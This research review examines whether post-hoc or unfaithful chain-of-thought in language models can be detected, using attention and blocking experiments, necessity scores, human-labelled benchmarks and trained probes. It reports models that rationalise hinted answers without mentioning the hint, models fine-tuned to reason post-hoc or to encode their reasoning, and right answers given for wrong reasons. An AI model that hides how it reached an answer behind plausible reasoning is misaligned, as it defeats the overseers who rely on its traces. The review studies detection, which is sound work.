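The effects of blocking a sentence correlated only modestly with those of resampling, in which the team replaced a sentence and let the model continue from there. The correlation averaged 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Some disagreement is expected, since blocking is meant to measure a sentence's direct effect, while resampling also includes its indirect effect through the sentences in between. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking also puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training.

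The choice of text is the bigger limitation for detecting post-hoc reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues analysed only sentences before the point where the model gave the same answer in more than 98% of resamples, and they chose problems that the model often failed. This excludes the text after the model has settled on an answer, and most questions on which it has the answer from the start. A trace is most likely to be performative or post-hoc in those cases.

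### Can attention explain an answer?

In 2019, two papers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, with a single layer of attention added. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when the researchers removed the word. They could also often find a very different set of weights that produced almost the same output, which makes it hard to see how either set explains that output.

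In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the network fixed. A real network learns its attention together with everything else, so weights that no trained network would produce aren't a fair comparison. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different weights, those weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones. But they also found tasks where a network with evenly spread attention did about as well, so the weights could explain little about the network's performance. They concluded that the answer depends on the task and on what counts as an explanation.

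Evidence from reasoning traces supports both sides of this dispute. Bogdan and colleagues measured the correlation between how much weight receiver heads gave a sentence and how much that sentence affected later text. It was 0.22 when they used resampling and 0.19 when they blocked attention. These correlations are weak, so a reader who picked out important sentences by attention alone would often be wrong, which supports Jain and Wallace. But attention is still part of how the model computes its output. In Kang and colleagues' addition experiment, for example, freezing the attention weights changed how often the model followed an altered number.

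Attention weights are harder to interpret in a large language model than in the networks from 2019. By the middle layers, the activations at a token contain information from many earlier tokens. For example, Zahedi and colleagues could read "Texas" from the activations at the word "Dallas". A head that gives a high weight to "Dallas" may be retrieving "Texas", which appears nowhere in the text. Similarly, a head that gives a high weight to "375" in the theatre trace might be retrieving the result of the subtraction or an answer the model had before it started writing.

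### Would a post-hoc trace look different?

The most direct test would compare attention in traces known to be post-hoc with attention in other traces. A brief search found no study that does this.

The closest experiment is by Basu and Chakraborty, who compared attention on a model's real trace with attention on the same trace with its sentences shuffled. Shuffling should change attention if it responds to the content of the trace, but should make little difference if the model just gives some weight to that region of the text. They tested three models on five tasks, with 50 questions each, and treated a gap of at least seven percentage points as evidence that attention responded to the content.

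Qwen3-8B reached that threshold on four of the five tasks, even though Basu and Chakraborty regard its reasoning as sometimes decorative. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B never reached it. Its gap on mathematics was zero, yet they report that removing a sentence changed its answer 55% of the time. So this measure may show signs that a model reads its trace when the answer doesn't depend on the trace, and no such signs when it does.

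Neither conclusion is secure. The "decorative" label comes from the deletion test, which can give low scores to traces that a model needs. The stated reason for the seven-point threshold is a natural break in the results, but the gaps include 5, 6, 7 and 8, with no obvious break between them.

Basu and Chakraborty ran a smaller test on 15 mathematics problems, using a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. The final answer token gave 29% of its attention to the trace and 71% to the question. Many heads give a large weight to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. This inflates the question's share, so the split doesn't mean that the question mattered more.

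*Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) compared a model's attention when it wrote its reasoning before the answer and when it wrote the answer first. When the reasoning came first, almost all the tokens with high attention weights were in the reasoning. When the answer came first, there was no reasoning yet to attend to, so any difference is largely due to the order of the text. It is harder to detect when reasoning written before the answer played no part in choosing it.

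#### Traces that researchers could use

Traces suitable for comparing attention in post-hoc and ordinary reasoning already exist. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how to train a model to reason post-hoc. The prompt includes the correct answer and a request for plausible supporting reasoning, and the model learns to respond with a trace from the same set used to train an ordinary version. Since both versions learn from the same traces, differences in attention would be less likely to come from differences in wording.

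*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used a benchmark in which people had labelled traces as faithful or unfaithful. Among the traces with correct answers, annotators had judged 682 faithful and 107 post-hoc. Angdembay and colleagues tried to separate these two groups with text-based scores, a language model acting as judge, and probes. Comparing attention between the groups would avoid the problem with the self-reading results, because every answer is correct. Researchers could use only the traces from the two open models, because measuring attention requires access to a model's weights. The labels are also human judgements about the text, not records of what happened inside the model.

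Researchers could also use the traces that Peng and colleagues collected with and without a supplied answer, and measure how much attention went to that answer while the model was writing.

A drawback of supplying the answer in the prompt is that it gives the model obvious tokens to attend to. High attention weights on those tokens would help to detect an answer copied from a worksheet or a user's suggestion. This method might not help when the model recognises the answer at sight, because no particular token in the prompt contains it.

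In both cases, blocking attention would be a better test than measuring it. In the theatre problem, researchers could let the model finish its trace and then block attention from the answer to the trace. A model that needed the trace should no longer give 375, while one that already had the answer should still get it right from the question. This would be another way to test whether the answer depends on the text, without changing what the model wrote.

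## Can the quality of written reasoning be scored reliably?

Attention and activations are open only to people who can run the model themselves. Everyone else has to score the text, usually by asking a second language model to judge it. Such a score can measure at least four different things:

- validity: whether each step is correct, given the ones before it;
- support: whether the steps together justify the conclusion;
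- usefulness: whether writing the steps made the model more likely to reach its answer;
- faithfulness: whether the steps truly represent what produced the answer.

Suppose the question is whether 91 is a prime number. "91 is odd, and 91 is less than 100, so it is not prime" consists of true steps and a true conclusion, but the steps don't support it. Now suppose a model says that 91 is prime, then switches when the user adds that a teacher says it isn't. The second trace reads:

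1. 7 × 13 = 91.
2. A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself.
3. So 91 is not prime.

This is a complete proof and deserves full marks for validity and support. It is also a rationalisation if the teacher's opinion settled the answer before the model wrote anything. The proof gives the reader good reason to believe that 91 isn't prime, but it doesn't show that the model may also agree with the teacher when the teacher is wrong about 97.

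Angdembay and colleagues collected real traces of this kind. They took problems that a model had got wrong, asked again with a hint towards the right answer, and kept the traces that reached it without mentioning the hint. On one algebra problem, Llama-3.1-8B first answered E, then produced a coherent derivation of B after the hint. But Llama solved 59% of the same problems when asked again without a hint, so the hint may not have been decisive, and in some of the flawless derivations the model may have reasoned its way to the answer.

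### A right answer for the wrong reason

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) gave reasoning models logic problems for which the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation had to mention. Prolog is a programming language made of facts and rules. In English, a tiny program might contain the rule that anyone with training and a badge may enter the lab, and the facts that Ana has training and that Ana has a badge. It follows that Ana may enter. If the last fact is that Ben has a badge instead, nobody can prove that Ana may enter, because the program doesn't include a badge for her.

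The hardest programs had chains of rules 22 steps deep and a median length of 62,000 tokens. For each of 100 programs at this depth, the team wrote one provable query and one made unprovable by changing a single fact. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "not provable" for 84 of the 100 unprovable queries.

| GPT-5.5's explanation | Correct "not provable" answers |
|---|---|
| Cited the missing fact | 34 |
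| Blamed something that was provable | 21 |
| Vague or incomplete | 15 |
| No reasoning, only the answer | 14 |

Only the 21 are clearly right for the wrong reason. OpenAI releases only a summary of GPT-5.5's trace, so some of the 29 vague or empty explanations may have been adequate in the full trace. GPT-5.5 also did the sorting, and the team checked a tenth of it by hand.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full traces are public, correctly answered "not provable" 91 times, but only 11% of those traces cited the missing fact. It also gave that answer to 97 of the 100 provable queries. At this depth it answered "not provable" almost every time, so it got most of the unprovable queries right, but its overall accuracy was no better than chance.

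Al-Negheimish and colleagues call this reasoning unfaithful to the actual derivation of the query, meaning that it departs from the correct proof. That makes it invalid, but it might still be faithful to how the model reached its answer. A model that loses track of the proof in 62,000 tokens may conclude that a fact is missing, in which case the trace accurately records a mistake. Alternatively, the model may stop working through long chains, default to "not provable" and then choose a fact to cite as missing. Comparing the trace with the correct proof gives both cases the same score.

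### Which steps made a difference?

Usefulness is easier to measure than faithfulness, because researchers can rerun the model. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a step as the change it makes to the chance of reaching the trace's final answer:

A = P(answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(answer | trace before the step)

Each probability is an estimate from 50 new continuations. In one geometry trace, the model wrote two sentences suggesting that it might have made an error. The first left the probability unchanged, but the second, in which the model questioned the coordinates of one point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

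The team then tested whether language models could pick out the important steps by reading the traces. Capable judges beat a baseline based only on how common such steps were, but fell well short of the limit set by measurement noise. Training a judge for the task helped a lot on traces with wrong answers but much less on traces with right ones.

A model can reliably reach an answer that it still has to work out in writing, so a low score here doesn't mean that it could have skipped the step. Du and colleagues overlook this when they interpret one of their main results. With thinking mode turned on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to be right from the first step, up from 24%, and they describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But every continuation from the first step includes the rest of the reasoning, so the figure doesn't show that the model already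 has the answer.

A low starting probability is more informative. When the Qwen3 models gave a wrong answer without thinking mode, the probability of that answer had been high throughout in only 1–3% of cases, and in nearly all the others it rose from a low start. With thinking mode on, it had been high throughout in 12.4% of cases. A low starting probability means that the prompt alone did not fix the answer, so few of these wrong answers look pre-committed.

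### Sorting steps by mental process

Other researchers score a trace by the kinds of thinking it seems to contain. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sort steps into seventeen categories in five groups:

- analysis, such as restating the problem or recalling earlier results;
- inference, such as deduction;
- judgment, such as comparing options or settling on an answer;
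- suggestion, such as proposing a hypothesis or an analogy;
- reflection, such as checking a step or working out why an attempt failed.

People labelled 9,841 steps of mathematical reasoning, mostly by DeepSeek-R1, and a language model labelled another 267,693. Hypotheses and analogies were more common in traces with wrong answers, and they also came later. On average, hypotheses came 35% of the way through traces with right answers and 47% of the way through those with wrong ones. For analogies, the figures were 40% and 48%. An early guess can suggest how to approach a problem, but a late one may be a substitute for a proof. Late guesses could also occur simply because the problem was hard and everything else had failed.

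In one trace with a wrong answer, the model used a half-remembered formula from a related puzzle and settled on 47, "given the time I've spent and the references I recall". This is a very weak argument for the answer, but it could well be a more faithful account of why the model stopped there than a tidy proof would have been.

The context of a check also mattered. DeepSeek-R1 usually checked its answer after stating it, but the checks fixed only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ's checks fixed none and made three right answers wrong. The team then took 62 answers that were still wrong after checking and prompted the models to diagnose the error, consider alternatives and adjust their strategy. The prompt corrected 43 of them. Because all 62 answers were wrong, the experiment can't show how many right answers the same prompt would overturn, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's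 second-look prompt overturned many.

#### Can automated labels be trusted?

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between their automated labels and the experts' with all labels pooled, but 0.59 with every category weighted equally, because agreement was lower in the rare categories. These include working out why an attempt failed, which is one of the more interesting things a trace can contain.

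They also checked four of their main categories by comparing right and wrong traces under both the automated and human labels. The automated estimates all fell inside the intervals from the human labels, but the check could hardly have failed, because those intervals came from about 30 traces and were so wide that all of them included zero.

An audit by Kou and colleagues shows that scoring can go wrong even when agreement looks decent. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning had made OLMo-3 revise its steps more often. A panel of ten annotators, who didn't know which version of the model had written each sentence, agreed on labels for 60 sentences. Two language models labelled the same sentences.

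| Who labelled | Revisions before training | Revisions after training | Kappa with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | |
| First judge | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| Second judge | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

Revisions became much more common according to the panel's labels but halved according to the first judge's, because that judge had labelled so many sentences from the earlier version as revisions. The second judge found the same trend as the panel, so the paper's warning that automated judges can reverse a trend is based on one of two judges and a small sample. The panel reached its labels through discussion, so nobody knows how often its members would have disagreed if they had labelled the sentences separately. Still, deciding whether a sentence revises a step should be much easier than deciding whether a trace is faithful.

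### Models trained to rationalise

To check a faithfulness score, researchers need reasoning traces whose origin they know. *SIFT* (2026) notes that nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers must either plant a cause or rely on expert opinion. Zaman and Srivastava's *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) plants the cause by editing the model, then counts how often a score ranks the faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* goes further and trains whole models to have a particular fault.

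| Fault | What the model learned to write | Score designed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | Reasoning for an answer given in the prompt | Necessity: remove the trace |
| Encoded reasoning | Reasoning with numbers and key terms in code | Paraphrasability: reword the trace |
| Internalised reasoning | Reasoning from an unrelated task, then the right answer | Substantivity: swap in an unrelated trace |

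The team fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle, such as date calculations. They picked puzzles that another small model solved less than 20% of the time without a trace and more than 90% with one. If p is the probability of the model's answer after its own trace and p₀ is the probability with no trace, then

necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀)

A necessity score near 1 means that the answer depends on the trace, and a score near 0 means that it doesn't. The score identified the post-hoc models, and the gap between their scores and the starting model's grew during training. The other two scores also detected the faults they were designed to detect, though the rewording signal weakened late in training on one puzzle.

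The formula behaves oddly when the model is nearly certain, as some invented values show:

| Probability with the trace | Probability without it | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

A trace that raises the model's probability for its answer from 90% to 99% scores higher than one that raises it from 10% to 50%, even though the model already had the answer in the first case. An answer the model had already settled on could therefore be mistaken for one that depended on the trace.

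A bigger problem with the test is that when the team measured necessity in the post-hoc models, the prompt still contained the right answer, along with an instruction not to reason. Any model that can copy a number would answer correctly without a reasoning trace. The result shows that necessity can detect an answer supplied in the prompt, which is useful, but not that it can detect a model that settles on its own answer before reasoning. Training did strengthen the effect, perhaps by teaching the model to rely on the answer it was given.

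#### Do they resemble natural cases?

Angdembay and colleagues asked seven models either to solve mathematics problems or to justify a given answer, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of trace apart. The probes did better than chance for all seven models. The team then tested these probes, and probes trained on the unmentioned hints, on ordinary traces that human experts had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers.

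| Probe learned from | Experts' labels, wrong answers | Experts' labels, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traces written to justify a given answer | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Traces that followed an unmentioned hint | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Only the 0.62 result was reliably above chance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, neither kind of probe clearly transferred, although probes trained on hints in logic questions did slightly better than chance on wrong answers.

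So a model told to justify an answer is probably a poor stand-in for one that rationalises unprompted. One possible reason is that the instructed model is openly following an instruction, and a probe may detect that instead. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Llama had only 26 traces that experts judged unfaithful despite a right answer, which is a very small sample for detecting anything, and the experts could also be wrong.

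### Judging one trace at a time

Those expert labels come from Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), who built *FaithCoT-Bench* to test whether a detector can identify individual unfaithful traces. They collected over 1,000 traces from two open and two closed models on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each trace, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. The experts judged 23% of the traces with right answers and 52% of those with wrong answers to be unfaithful.

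The experts relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. They classed about 42% of the unfaithful traces as post-hoc. Most of the rest were "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps don't really connect to each other or to the answer. But a model that actually reasoned that badly would have written a faithful trace, so this category mixes weak support with unfaithfulness, which the benchmark is meant to keep apart. The labels have also changed, from 185 unfaithful traces with right answers in the paper to 107 in the later release that Angdembay and colleagues used.

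Shen and colleagues tested eleven detectors. These are average F1 scores for some of them, calculated from the published results for each model and subject:

| Detector | Two open models | Two closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Insert a mistake and see if the answer changes | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Language model judges each step | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Language model judges the whole trace | 0.72 | 0.52 |

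Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible traces, which makes unfaithfulness harder to detect. But random guessing also scores lower on the closed models, because they have fewer unfaithful traces to find. The best judge beats guessing by 0.32 on the open models and 0.28 on the closed ones, a small difference.

Judging the whole trace worked best, but a judge that does this reads the same text as the experts and looks for the same signs, so its success may only show that people and language models have the same idea of what rationalisation looks like.

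#### Right and wrong answers separately

Because unfaithful labels are much more common on wrong answers, a detector could score well by spotting errors. Angdembay and colleagues found that predicting the labels from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUC of 0.70. Their own judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.78 without seeing the right answer. When they split the traces by correctness, it scored 0.83 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. Correctness can't explain either score, since it is the same for every trace within a group. None of the automated metrics they tested was detectably better than chance on the wrong answers.

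A metric based on removing steps did worse than chance overall (AUC 0.35), because the traces that experts called unfaithful depended on their steps *more* than the faithful ones did. Angdembay and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since only a model that solved the problem can fill in a missing step. Jia and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they tested a necessity score, based on blocking attention to the trace, on two models whose ranking they thought they knew. Necessity detects a model that copies its answer from the prompt, but it may rate traces that people find suspicious as more faithful.

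Detectors that look inside the model do somewhat better. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a lens to read words from each layer as the trace progresses, and trains a classifier on how those words change. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful traces caught and the share of faithful ones passed, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier averaged 0.75 for a Qwen model and 0.74 for a Llama model, against 0.66 and 0.64 for the best alternatives. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a map of the model's internal computation with a map of the written sentences, and also reports better results than earlier detectors. The map of the sentences also comes from the model's activations, so the method does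 not quite compare the model's internal computation with its written output. On FaithCoT-Bench, detectors that look inside the model are still scored only on whether they match experts' reading of the text.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a detector caught 90% of post-hoc traces and wrongly flagged only 10% of the others, which would be much better than anything above. If 100 out of 1,000 traces were post-hoc, it would flag 90 of them and 90 of the remaining 900, so half of its flags would be false.

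| Post-hoc traces per 1,000 | Caught | Wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 90% | 10% | 234 | 74 | 76% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 25% | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The first row uses roughly the share of unfaithful traces in the FaithCoT-Bench release, so the same detector would look far better on that benchmark than in a setting where post-hoc traces are rarer. The third row is closer to what Wang and colleagues achieved, if their detector makes both kinds of error equally often.

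A flagged trace could still be worth checking again. In the second row, only 10 of the 820 unflagged traces are post-hoc. Running a second, equally good test on the 180 flagged traces would leave 81 correct flags and 9 false ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two judges reading the same text probably don't, but a judge and a probe might. On Llama's wrong answers, Angdembay and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two sets of scores, and combining them did modestly better than using the judge alone.
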